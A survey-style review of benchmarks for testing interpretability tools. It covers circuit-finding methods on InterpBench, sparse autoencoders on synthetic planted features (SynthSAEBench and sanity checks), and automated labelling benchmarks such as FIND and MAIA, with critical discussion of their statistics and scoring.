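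The methods treat a network as a graph, whose edges are the paths from one component to another:

- ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each edge that has too little effect.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once.
- EAP-IG averages gradients over a series of intermediate steps, which makes the estimates more accurate.
- Subnetwork probing (SP) trains a mask that keeps as few components as possible. A variant, Edge SP, masks edges instead.

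The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen circuit edge above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. Guessing gives 0.5. Gupta and colleagues then compared the methods in pairs, using a significance test and an effect size, the chance that one method's score on a random network exceeds the other's. For ACDC against the rest, they report:

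| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size in favour of ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| SP | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edge SP | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The advantages over EAP and ordinary SP are large. An earlier comparison on a few tasks, which relied mainly on circuits found by hand, had found ACDC and SP about equally good, so testing on known circuits showed a difference between two methods that had been hard to tell apart. EAP may have done poorly partly because these networks have unusually small gradients.

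The other two rows support weaker conclusions than Gupta and colleagues draw. They describe ACDC as substantially better than Edge SP, but the effect size of 0.541 is below 0.56, their minimum for a small effect. The p-value of 0.028 would also not be significant after a standard correction for ten pairwise comparisons, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. They say EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but a non-significant difference across 16 networks doesn't establish that the two methods are equal.

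Tan and colleagues reran all five methods on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench, chosen so that no two had closely related programs or circuits. EAP-IG had the highest median score.

Tan and colleagues also used the known circuits as training data, much as Lacomis and colleagues used original variable names to train DIRE. A graph neural network learned from 25 networks which edges belong to a circuit, then scored the edges of the 16 test networks. Tan and colleagues kept related programs on the same side of the split to avoid the overlap that had inflated DIRE's scores. The median score was 0.946, just below EAP-IG's. It fell only to 0.926 when they prevented the model from passing information between edges, so most of the model's success came from scoring each edge separately.

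### What a known circuit settles about a label

In the answer key for the trained `frac_prevs` network, the first layer's MLP computes `is_x` and one head in the second layer computes `frac_prevs`. The key doesn't specify the direction in the residual stream along which the MLP writes `is_x`, or which of the MLP's neurons help compute it.

Training swaps the MLP's entire output, so the output as a whole has to act like `is_x`, but the network can represent that value in any way that works. The value could lie along one direction or several. The MLP could even encode which letter each token is, as long as the later head doesn't use that information. The known circuit therefore provides no correct labels for individual neurons, directions or SAE latents, which are what researchers usually label. Similarly, if a stripped binary had kept its symbol table but lost every record of its variables,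 a tester could check the names of functions but not the names of the values inside them.

The key also doesn't specify how a head computes its output. One part of an attention head determines which positions it reads from, and another determines what it copies from them. Gupta and colleagues don't constrain these parts, so a trained head might use either or both to solve the task. They therefore score circuit-finding methods on whole heads. For `frac_prevs`, "reads equally from all tokens so far" is a correct label for the compiled head, but could be wrong for its trained counterpart, even though both output the same fraction.

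At the level of whole components, a tester can check a description against the program. Gupta and colleagues write that their benchmark isn't suitable for evaluating natural-language descriptions, but Khan and colleagues' notes show that networks trained in this way can be used for this if somebody writes the descriptions. A network that squares numbers and one that takes their sine can have identical circuits, so the tester needs the program to tell which description is right.

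Researchers can also use the method to test whether a tool gives consistent labels. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* used strict training to put the same program into transformers with two to six layers, two to eight heads and between 32 and 2,048 dimensions. This resembles compiling the same source code at several optimisation levels. A good labelling tool should give the component that computes `is_x` the same description in all of these networks, wherever it is.

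Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs. In principle, an SAE trained on one of these networks should recover the values that the circuit computes. But each network performs only one small task, so they expected too few features for the results to mean much.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, which predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components and keeps only the strongest connections. On InterpBench's 16 main networks and the IOI task, its circuits were about as accurate as those of EAP and EAP-IG, and it needed much less computing time. Yin and colleagues then used it to find connections between SAE latents in models with up to 9 billion parameters. The benchmark supports the claim that CircuitLasso can find connections between the components of small networks, but it doesn't test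 the connections between latents or the labels that make those connections readable.

Gupta and colleagues suggest training networks with subspaces instead of whole heads as the units. In the IIT loss, Π(V) would then be a chosen set of directions, and a swap would replace only the part of the activation that lies along them. The answer key would then include entries for subspaces, which it now lacks. Tan and colleagues' 2026 additions still assign variables to whole heads and MLPs.

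### Several circuits in one network

Many neurons in language models respond to unrelated things, but an InterpBench network performs only one task, so its components don't need to. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to change this by training several circuits into one transformer with a shared MLP.

They began with four tasks:

- Decide whether a string of parentheses is balanced.
- Decide whether it has more opening than closing parentheses.
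- Blank out a letter that repeats the one just before it.
- Blank out a letter that has appeared anywhere earlier.

For each task they wrote a target model by hand and checked that they could train it into a transformer on its own. They had to choose the data carefully because random strings of parentheses are almost never balanced, so a network could be right about 99% of the time by always answering "no". They therefore included many balanced strings, as well as strings that failed in specific ways, such as having equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order.

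To combine tasks, Anders and Garriga-Alonso started each input with a number identifying the task and assigned a spare attention head to read it. In an interchange intervention, if the base is a string of letters and the swap takes the task number from a string of parentheses, the target model has to apply a parenthesis task to letters. For these cases, they had the target model replace each letter with a random parenthesis.

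Anders and Garriga-Alonso also changed the training procedure. The original algorithm swaps one unused component at a time, so two unused heads could each learn to compensate when the other is swapped. They gave every unused component a 50% chance of being swapped at each step, so the network would sometimes have to work without any of them. They also combined the three losses into one update, which had worked poorly until they made the optimiser give less weight to earlier steps. Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the 69 networks they added to InterpBench after their main tests.

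Anders released the trained networks in August 2024 in a repository named *polysemantic-benchmarks*. He and Garriga-Alonso ran out of time to check whether the neurons in the shared MLPs were polysemantic, and they trained no SAEs on them. Two circuits can use different neurons in the same MLP, so a shared MLP doesn't necessarily contain polysemantic neurons. They acknowledge that superposition would require many more tasks or a much smaller residual stream.

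Even so, such a network could test labels in a way that the original InterpBench networks can't. Suppose one MLP serves a parenthesis task and a repeated-letter task. A tool tested only on strings of parentheses might describe the MLP's role in the first task well and miss its role in the second, much like a label for BERT's neuron 221 based on one dataset. With this network, the tester would know that the description was incomplete.

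Anders and Garriga-Alonso wanted polysemantic neurons to arise from training, as they do in ordinary networks, so they decided against assigning variables to overlapping subspaces, which would have forced individual neurons to serve several tasks. As a result, nobody knows in advance which neurons or directions an SAE should find.

They note in a footnote that if an SAE trained on one of these networks doesn't produce the expected latents, the SAE may have failed, or it may be right and the training may not have produced the intended computation. Swaps can partly distinguish these cases. If swapping the MLP's whole output changes the network's output exactly as in the target model, the MLP's output contains the variable somewhere. The tester can then swap only the part of it along one latent's direction. If no latent reproduces the effect, either the SAE missed the variable or the network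 stores it in a form that no single direction can capture.

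## Synthetic activations with planted features

Anders and Garriga-Alonso could not say which directions an SAE should find in their networks, because training had determined those directions. In a simpler test without a network, the experimenter picks a set of directions, makes artificial activation vectors by adding a few directions at a time, and trains an SAE on the vectors. The chosen directions are the planted features, and a good SAE should have latents that point along them.

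### Toy models of superposition

The best-known early work planted features in a network's input instead. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave a small network lists of numbers, with one number per feature and most of them zero. The network had to squeeze each list x into a shorter vector h and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Column i of W is the direction the network uses for feature i, so the researchers could read the directions from the weights after training.

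In one experiment, the network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When every feature was active on every input, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, and all five directions have length 1. Projecting the activation onto each direction gives 1 for the first feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative bias b removes the 0.31s. The scheme makes errors when several features are active at once, which rarely happens if features are sparse.

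These experiments showed when a small network will use superposition. The experimenter chose the features, and the network learned their directions during training. Testing an SAE is easier if the experimenter also chooses the directions and generates the activations from them, as Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did later in 2022. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) points out that toy experiments typically had fewer than ten features, which fired independently of each other.

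### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation

SynthSAEBench has 16,384 planted features in a space of 768 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drew the directions at random and then moved them slightly apart. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, or an angle of 81 degrees.

The program makes each activation in five steps:

1. It draws a random score for every feature from a normal distribution. The scores are slightly correlated.
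2. It makes a feature fire if its score is above a threshold. The most common feature fires 40% of the time, so its threshold is 0.25. The rarest fires once in 2,000 activations, so its threshold is 3.29.
3. It gives each firing feature a random strength, which averages between 4 and 5.
4. It turns off any feature whose parent is not firing.
5. It multiplies each direction by its strength, adds up the results and adds a fixed bias.

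If cᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction and b is the bias, the activation is

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

About 34 of the 16,384 strengths are above zero in a typical activation.

The parents in step 4 belong to 128 family trees. Each tree has one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, so the trees contain 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 have no relatives. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare a tree to "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever", since every golden retriever is also a dog. A dog can't be both a golden retriever and a poodle, so if several children of one parent would fire, the program keeps one at random. A child's strength also scales with its parent's. If a parent with an average strength of 5 fires at 6, a child with a strength of 4 goes up to 4 × 6/5 = 4.8.

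The family trees make features depend on each other much more strongly than the correlated scores do. With the benchmark's settings, the correlation between two features' scores typically has a magnitude of only about 0.05.

### Two measures of recovery

An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how active each latent is, and a decoder, which contains the latents' directions. SynthSAEBench has one measure for the encoder and another for the decoder.

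Matched cosine similarity checks the directions. An algorithm pairs each latent with a different planted feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The score is the average over the pairs:

(1/M) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

Here wⱼ is the direction of latent j, dᵢ is the feature paired with it, and M is the number of pairs. Both wⱼ and dᵢ have length 1. Researchers call this the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

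Firing F1 measures how closely the inputs on which each latent fires match those on which the nearest planted feature fires. Precision is the share of the latent's firings when the feature also fired, and recall is the share of the feature's firings when the latent also fired. F1 combines the two, as it does for function names.

Consider two planted features, d₁ and d₂, which are at right angles and always fire together with equal strength c. Every activation they produce is

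c(d₁ + d₂) = √2c × (d₁ + d₂)/√2

The vector (d₁ + d₂)/√2 has length 1 and lies at 45 degrees to both features. An SAE can therefore reproduce every activation perfectly with a single latent along that direction, although its cosine similarity with each feature is only 1/√2, or 0.71. With c = 1, the two possible solutions compare like this:

| Solution | Reconstruction error | Total activation | Cosine similarity | F1 |
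|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for each feature | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One latent at 45 degrees | 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 |

A standard SAE's training penalises total activation, so it favours the merged latent. The merged latent also has a perfect F1 score for d₁, because it fires exactly when d₁ does.

In this extreme case, the low cosine similarity may seem unfair because the activations contain no evidence that there were two features. Only the program that generated the data records both. Similarly, a binary may contain no evidence that the compiler inlined `checksum` into `send_packet`.

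The merged latent is more clearly wrong if the features sometimes fire separately, because it can then no longer reproduce every activation. Suppose that both features fire in 80 activations, d₁ fires alone in 10, and d₂ fires alone in 10. A merged latent that fires in all 100 has a recall of 100% and a precision of 90% for d₁, so its F1 is 0.95. Its cosine similarity with d₁ is still 0.71.

Parent and child features can cause a different error. An SAE can reduce activation by including the parent's direction in the child's latent and leaving the parent's latent off whenever the child fires. If the child fires in a quarter of the cases where the parent does, the parent's latent has a recall of 75%. Barez and colleagues describe this error, called absorption, in real SAEs.

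### Results by type of SAE

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on 200 million activations each. The types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents:

- Standard SAEs penalise total activation.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and set any activation below it to zero.
- BatchTopK SAEs process a batch of activations together and keep only the strongest latent activations in the whole batch.
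- Matryoshka SAEs work like BatchTopK, but the first 128 latents must also reconstruct the activations on their own, as must the first 512 and the first 2,048. This encourages early latents to represent general features.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time. Each choice is the latent that best fits whatever the earlier ones have left unexplained.

All the SAEs had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of planted features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this because they think SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features.

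Decode Research's online documentation for *SynthSAEBench* lists the scores for SAEs with an average of 25 active latents. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| Type of SAE | Firing F1 | Matched cosine similarity | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
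| Standard | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

All five types did much better than latents with random directions, which would have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the nearest planted feature, but none came close to recovering the features exactly.

Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction and the worst F1. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the planted directions overlap more. The other SAE types then reconstructed the activations less well, but Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed them better, even as both of their recovery scores fell. They conclude that Matching Pursuit SAEs exploit the overlap. A latent that corresponds to none of the features present can still reduce the remaining error a little, and a method that picks latents one by one is good at finding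 such latents. Nobody can measure recovery directly on a language model, so researchers there could have mistaken the better reconstruction for progress.

The Matryoshka SAE's large lead in F1 depends partly on the number of active latents. With 20 active latents instead of 25, JumpReLU rises to 0.824 and BatchTopK to 0.818, while Matryoshka falls to 0.860. Decode Research attributes the better results at 20 to absorption. It reports both settings because someone using an SAE can choose whichever works best.

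The activations contain enough information for a much higher F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the 4,096 most common features, and the probes had an average F1 of 0.974. Unlike the SAEs, the probes were trained on the correct answers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore argue that the bottleneck is SAEs and how people train them, not the hypothesis that features are directions. That is right for this benchmark, where the hypothesis is true by construction, but SAEs could fail on language models for both reasons.

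An AI agent soon closed most of the gap. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes how one of the benchmark's creators told Claude Opus 4.6 to improve the scores and left it to run experiments overnight. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 by morning and to 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from the researcher. Claude adapted one idea from a 2010 paper on an older technique, making the encoder refine its first estimate of the activations over several steps. When the researcher and Claude later tried more steps, explained variance rose but the latents stopped tracking the planted features, much as with Matching Pursuit.

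Matched cosine similarity improved less, from 0.78 to 0.84. The researcher estimates that an SAE with 4,096 latents can reach at most about 0.87 with the usual training objective, even if every latent fires perfectly. The researcher also suspects that Claude tuned the SAE too closely to this one set of planted features. The researcher had not shown that the gains carry over to language models.

### High explained variance with few features recovered

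Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a wider gap between reconstruction and recovery. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 firing at a time. The test was easier than SynthSAEBench in some respects, because the features had no hierarchy and fired independently, and each SAE had as many latents as there were planted features.

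In the first version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. A fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for each activation, whereas BatchTopK lets the number vary within a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

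In the second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as seems to happen in language models. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Given the range of frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for 50% to 60% of all firings. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance while missing more than 90% of the features.

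Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would be harder, because real features don't fire independently. But their test also packs features unusually close together. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a feature's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour is about 0.36, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that this similarity would stay below 0.1 even with ten trillion features in 6,000 dimensions, a more typical size for a large language model. The recovery rates of 7% to 9% may therefore be too pessimistic.

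Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types of sparse autoencoder on SynthSAEBench. TopK came first, with an average cosine similarity of 0.644 when it kept 20 latents, and Matryoshka came last with 0.309. The benchmark's creators had ranked Matryoshka first among the types they tested, which didn't include TopK. In their test, Matryoshka scored 0.746 with 20 active latents.

The two figures measure different things. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average over pairs, so with 4,096 latents they leave three quarters of the planted features out of the score. Korznikov and colleagues find the latent nearest to each planted feature, so features that the SAE missed lower the average. Korznikov and colleagues probably also used wider SAEs, since TopK reached 0.825 with 100 active latents, and 4,096 latents could hardly come that close to 16,384 features. Even when every planted feature is known,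 the ranking depends on whether the score measures how good the latents are or how many of the features they cover.

### Random directions in a language model

Nobody knows the correct features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different test for SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. They compared ordinary SAEs with ones in which they had fixed one part at random values. If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has learned the model's features, the ordinary SAEs should score far better.

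There were three of these baselines. The first had random directions that never changed. In the second, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had a random encoder, so that training could adjust the level at which a latent fired but not the pattern it responded to. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents:

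| Score | Fully trained | Directions near random | Directions random | Encoder random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also scored labels, using detection on 200 latents from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini wrote the labels and, in separate sessions, used them to judge which passages activated each latent. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with near-random directions, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

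The paper's claim that its baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. Which baseline comes closest depends on the score, and none comes close on all of them. Across two models, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for detecting concepts and 20 of 30 for editing. The label scores come from a single run, so they have no significance test.

The baseline with the best label score is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. More importantly, the baseline's encoder could learn freely. The encoder determines which passages activate a latent, and the label test uses only that information. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents had a label score above 0.7.

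The results are still a serious problem for anyone who takes a good label score as evidence that a latent's direction is right. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

A second experiment shows more directly that the label score does not depend on the latents' directions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) took a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B and shuffled its directions, so that each latent kept its activations but got another latent's direction. The average label score stayed at 0.790, while the score for editing facts fell from 0.697 to 0.290. When Chanin replaced the SAE's weights with random ones, the label score fell to 0.694, so it does depend on what the encoder has learned.

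### Checking the usual scores against planted features

Chanin also used planted features to test several scores from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models. People use these scores because they can't measure recovery on language models. They can measure it on synthetic activations, so Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and checked whether each score ranked them in the same order as matched cosine similarity did.

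This required artificial versions of three SAEBench tests:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a concept from a few latents. The artificial version asks, for example, whether planted feature 1,347 is firing.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains classifiers for four related concepts, removes the latents that matter most to one of them, and checks that the other three still work. The artificial version uses four children of one parent.
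- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data where two concepts always occur together, such as a profession and a gender. It then removes the latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears.

A rank correlation of +1 means that the score puts the SAEs in the same order as matched cosine similarity, and −1 means the reverse order:

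| Score | Few latents | Many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1 or 16 latents used) | +0.70 | +0.49 |
| TPP (10 or 500 latents removed) | −0.03 | +0.60 |
| SCR (10 or 500 latents removed) | +0.65 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best, although it does not separate good SAEs from better ones well. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with accuracy above 0.99, even though their matched cosine similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

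TPP at its usual setting of 10 was unrelated to recovery of the features it was testing. When Chanin used features too rare for the SAEs to have latents for, the correlation was +0.42, although a sound score should show no relationship in that case.

Chanin also tested SCR on a perfect SAE, whose 4,096 latents had the exact planted directions and the exact activations. At its usual setting, SCR scored this SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This is better evidence against SCR than the correlations, which depend on how the experimenter generates the activations. When Chanin changed how often features fired or how much their strengths varied, SCR's correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, though each case had only five trained SAEs. Chanin recommends avoiding both TPP and SCR, and found that on Gemma 2 2B both scores could get worse as an SAE trained for longer.

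This test did not include the label score, because that score needs passages of text for a language model to read, and synthetic activations don't come from any text.

### Finding the unit before choosing the words

Each planted feature is a random vector. The comparison with dogs and golden retrievers explains how the family trees work, but no feature in the benchmark represents a dog. The answer key gives each feature's exact direction, the activations on which it fires, and how strongly it fires, but doesn't include a verbal label for any feature. It also can't show a feature's effect on later computation, because there are no later layers to process the activations.

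This resembles a stripped binary that has lost all its function names but kept a list of where each function begins and ends. The list still helps test names, because a name can't be right if it is attached to the wrong stretch of code.

Just as XFL will name even half a function, a language model will label a latent whether or not it corresponds to a feature. Suppose a network represents dogs and leashes separately, and an SAE merges them into one latent because they often occur together. The passages that activate this latent most strongly will mention both, so the label might be "dog walking". That label could score well on ordinary text even though the network has no dog-walking feature. The SAE has to separate the two features before either can be labeled correctly, so rewording the label can't fix the problem.

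How closely the unit has to match the planted feature depends on what the label describes. If the label says what activates a latent, F1 is the more relevant measure. If it says what the latent does to the network, the direction matters too. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.84 to a planted feature, the average for Claude's improved SAE, has only about 71% of its squared length along that feature. It might fire at exactly the right times and deserve its label as a detector, but adding its direction to a network's activations would also add parts of other features.

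To test the wording of labels too, an experimenter could tie each planted feature to a property of real text. For instance, one feature could fire whenever a passage mentions a dog. A labelling tool would then have passages to read, and the experimenter would have chosen the correct description before the tool ran, as a programmer chooses a function name. As with RASP variables, this would work only for properties that the experimenter can test for reliably.

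## Functions and units whose correct description is known

A tester who writes a small program also knows what it does before any labelling tool describes it. Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues (2023) used this to build *FIND*, a benchmark of 2,275 functions. A tool must work out what each function does by running it on any inputs it chooses, without seeing the code. Earlier tests of this kind were very small; OpenAI's 2023 work on labelling neurons, for example, included only 19 artificial puzzles.

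### Functions that imitate parts of a network

FIND has 1,000 functions that take numbers, 1,000 that take strings of letters and 275 that take words. A numeric function starts from a simple formula, such as ax + b or |x|. Schwettmann and colleagues made the task harder in four ways, each of which affects about 15% of the numeric functions:

- They add random noise to the output.
- They replace the output over part of the range with values close to the function's average. The tool has to report where this part begins and ends.
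- They train a small neural network to imitate the formula, and use the network instead.
- They add or multiply two formulas.

The string functions perform operations such as reversing a word or replacing one letter with another. In 70% of them, one operation follows another, so "apple" might become "elppa" and then "elppb".

The word functions are the most similar to the units that labelling tools usually describe. Of the word functions, 140 measure how closely a word relates to a concept such as "plants and botany", and another 60 respond to either of two concepts, like a simple polysemantic neuron. The remaining 75 apply a factual rule, such as giving the capital of a country. Two thirds of these rules have an exception; for instance, one function returns "undefined" for countries in South America.

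Nobody can write an exact test for whether a word relates to botany, so Schwettmann and colleagues had a language model, Vicuna-13B, do the judging. They instruct Vicuna to answer 1 if the word relates to the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The function then returns

s = p₁/(p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna assigns to the two answers. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the output is 0.75. The correct description is the concept named in the instruction.

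This allows FIND to include concepts that a RASP programmer couldn't define. But the instruction only says what Vicuna should do. Schwettmann and colleagues checked each function on ten words that people had associated with its concept and ten words from other concepts. The outputs averaged 0.85 for related words and 0.08 for unrelated ones, but some functions matched their descriptions poorly:

| Concept in the instruction | Average output for related words | Average output for unrelated words |
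|---|---|---|
| Plants and botany | 0.994 | 0.189 |
| Hiking | 0.384 | 0.018 |
| Linguistics | 0.995 | 0.464 |
| The relationship of an element to its class | 0.893 | 0.708 |

A description of the linguistics function as responding to many unrelated words would be more accurate than the official one, but a tool that produced it might receive a lower score as a result.

### How FIND judges a description

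In the main experiment, a language model chooses inputs to a function, sees the outputs, and uses them to decide what to try next. GPT-4 averaged about four rounds per function before writing a description. Llama 2 often made up the outputs instead of running the function.

For numbers and strings, the agent also writes code, which a tester can run. If f is the true function and g is the agent's version, a numeric answer passes when

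E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1

for x between −128 and 128. For strings, the tester compares the outputs on ten inputs and accepts only exact matches.

Verbal descriptions are harder to judge. MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* gives the example of an agent that describes a function as responding to road transport but not to air or sea travel. The official answer is "ground transportation". The two descriptions differ on trains, but someone comparing them quickly might not notice. When Schwettmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare descriptions directly, it treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same.

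They therefore test whether a description helps a second model recognise what the function does. The second model is given the description and three examples, such as "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU" for a concept function, and has to choose the one that comes from the function. It does this ten times for each function. Given the official descriptions, it chose correctly at least 95% of the time, and its scores for individual functions correlated with those of human judges at about 0.9.

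These are GPT-4's results. In two of the conditions, Schwettmann and colleagues supplied ten inputs, two of them related to the function:

| Functions | What they scored | GPT-4 chose all inputs | Ten inputs supplied, no experiments | Ten inputs supplied, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Code | 33% | – | – |
| Strings | Code | 23% | – | – |
| Strings | Description | 82% | – | – |
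| Word concepts | Description | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Factual rules | Description | 78% | 74% | 92% |

Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. That figure depends heavily on the scoring method, since GPT-4's work on strings scored 82% by one method and 23% by the other. The scores for descriptions also include lucky guesses. Choosing at random among three examples gives 33%, so a score of 56% overstates the share of concepts that GPT-4 described correctly.

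The three-way choice also lets vague descriptions pass. Only two of the ten tests for a rule with an exception involve the exception, so an agent that misses it can still score 80%. GPT-4 missed the exception in almost every case, yet descriptions of rules with exceptions scored slightly higher than descriptions of rules without them.

GPT-4 scored low on word concepts largely because it had trouble finding words that the function responds to. It tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. It did much better when given two related words. Labelling tools for real networks usually start from such examples, so the 89% figure is more relevant to them.

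There seem to be no published FIND results for the much stronger models of 2026. Better scores would not change how these functions differ from the parts of a network. A FIND function doesn't share neurons with other functions, and no later layer uses its output. The tester also gives the tool the right unit from the start. Schwettmann and colleagues describe FIND as a test of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for interpreting networks.

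### Synthetic neurons for images

Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built a similar test for neurons that respond to images. Their agent, MAIA, uses GPT-4V, a language model that can also take images as input. MAIA can look up the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly, generate new images, edit them and measure the neuron's response. If a neuron responds to a picture of a child in a bow tie, MAIA can replace the bow tie with a plain shirt and check whether the activation drops.

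To compare MAIA's descriptions with known answers, Shaham and colleagues made 85 synthetic neurons. Each one runs an existing object detector on a picture with a text query such as "stripes", and the neuron's activation is the detector's confidence that the picture contains stripes. Some neurons respond to either of two things, such as a shoe or a boat. Others respond to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

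These combinations reveal common labeling errors. The label "shoe" is too narrow for a neuron that also responds to boats, and "dog" is too broad for one that does not respond to dogs without leashes. If every example shows a dog on a leash, a tool can discover that "dog" is too broad only by testing a picture of a dog without a leash.

The concepts came from a collection of 60,000 descriptions that people had written for neurons in trained vision models, so they resemble labels that researchers use. But Shaham and colleagues could include only concepts that their detector finds reliably. This ruled out some of the units that are hardest to describe, such as neurons that detect edges or that respond to the spoke-like pattern common to flower petals and bicycle wheels.

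Human judges saw the correct label and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched the label better. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, an earlier tool that doesn't run experiments, 73% of the time. For a quarter of the neurons, they also compared MAIA's descriptions with those of human experts who had used the same tools, and preferred MAIA's 53% of the time. The judges had to choose one description even if both were poor, so these figures don't show how many of MAIA's descriptions were right.

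Shaham and colleagues also report that MAIA sometimes stopped too early. If a generated image activated a neuron more strongly than any real one had, MAIA might base its whole description on that image.

MAIA remains in use. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran it with the newer GPT-4o on neurons from two ordinary vision networks, which cost about $65 and $116 per 100 neurons. On the first attempt, MAIA produced no description for roughly 10 neurons in one network and 20 in the other. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version that must answer after 25 rounds of experiments.

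### Units that training ties to a name

Some units in real networks also have known labels, because training ties them to a concept that somebody chose. Oikarinen and colleagues used three kinds:

- **Output neurons.** ImageNet is a collection of pictures in 1,000 categories. A classifier trained on it has one output neuron per category, and training pushes the "goldfish" neuron up on pictures of goldfish and down on everything else. GPT-2 has one output neuron for each token, which should be high when that token comes next.
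- **Concept neurons.** A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of concepts that people have labelled in the training data, then bases its final answer on those predictions. Oikarinen and colleagues trained one to identify birds, with 112 neurons for properties such as wing colour.
- **Linear probes.** Oikarinen and colleagues trained probes to detect the same 112 properties from the activations of CLIP, a finished model that matches images to text. Each probe corresponds to a direction in those activations.

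The bird model has to use its concept neurons to reach an answer, but CLIP never had to use the probes' directions. A probe therefore shows that the information is present in CLIP, but not that CLIP uses it.

Oikarinen and colleagues used these units to test methods for scoring labels, not the tools that write them. With 1,000 output neurons and 1,000 category names, there are a million possible pairs, of which 1,000 are correct. A scoring method rates each pair by how well the neuron's activations match the pictures that fit the name. They then rank all the pairs by score and calculate the area under the precision-recall curve. The area is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one, and about 0.001 if the ranking is random.

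The best method on average was ordinary correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of the concept. It scored 0.877 across ten settings:

| Units | Concepts labelled in the dataset | Concepts labelled by another model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ImageNet categories | 0.9998 | 0.974 |
| The same, plus 400 broader categories | 0.940 | 0.703 |
| 365 types of place | 0.969 | 0.833 |
| 112 concept neurons for birds | 0.888 | – |
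| 112 linear probes for birds | 0.468 | – |
| 500 output tokens of GPT-2 small | 0.992 | – |
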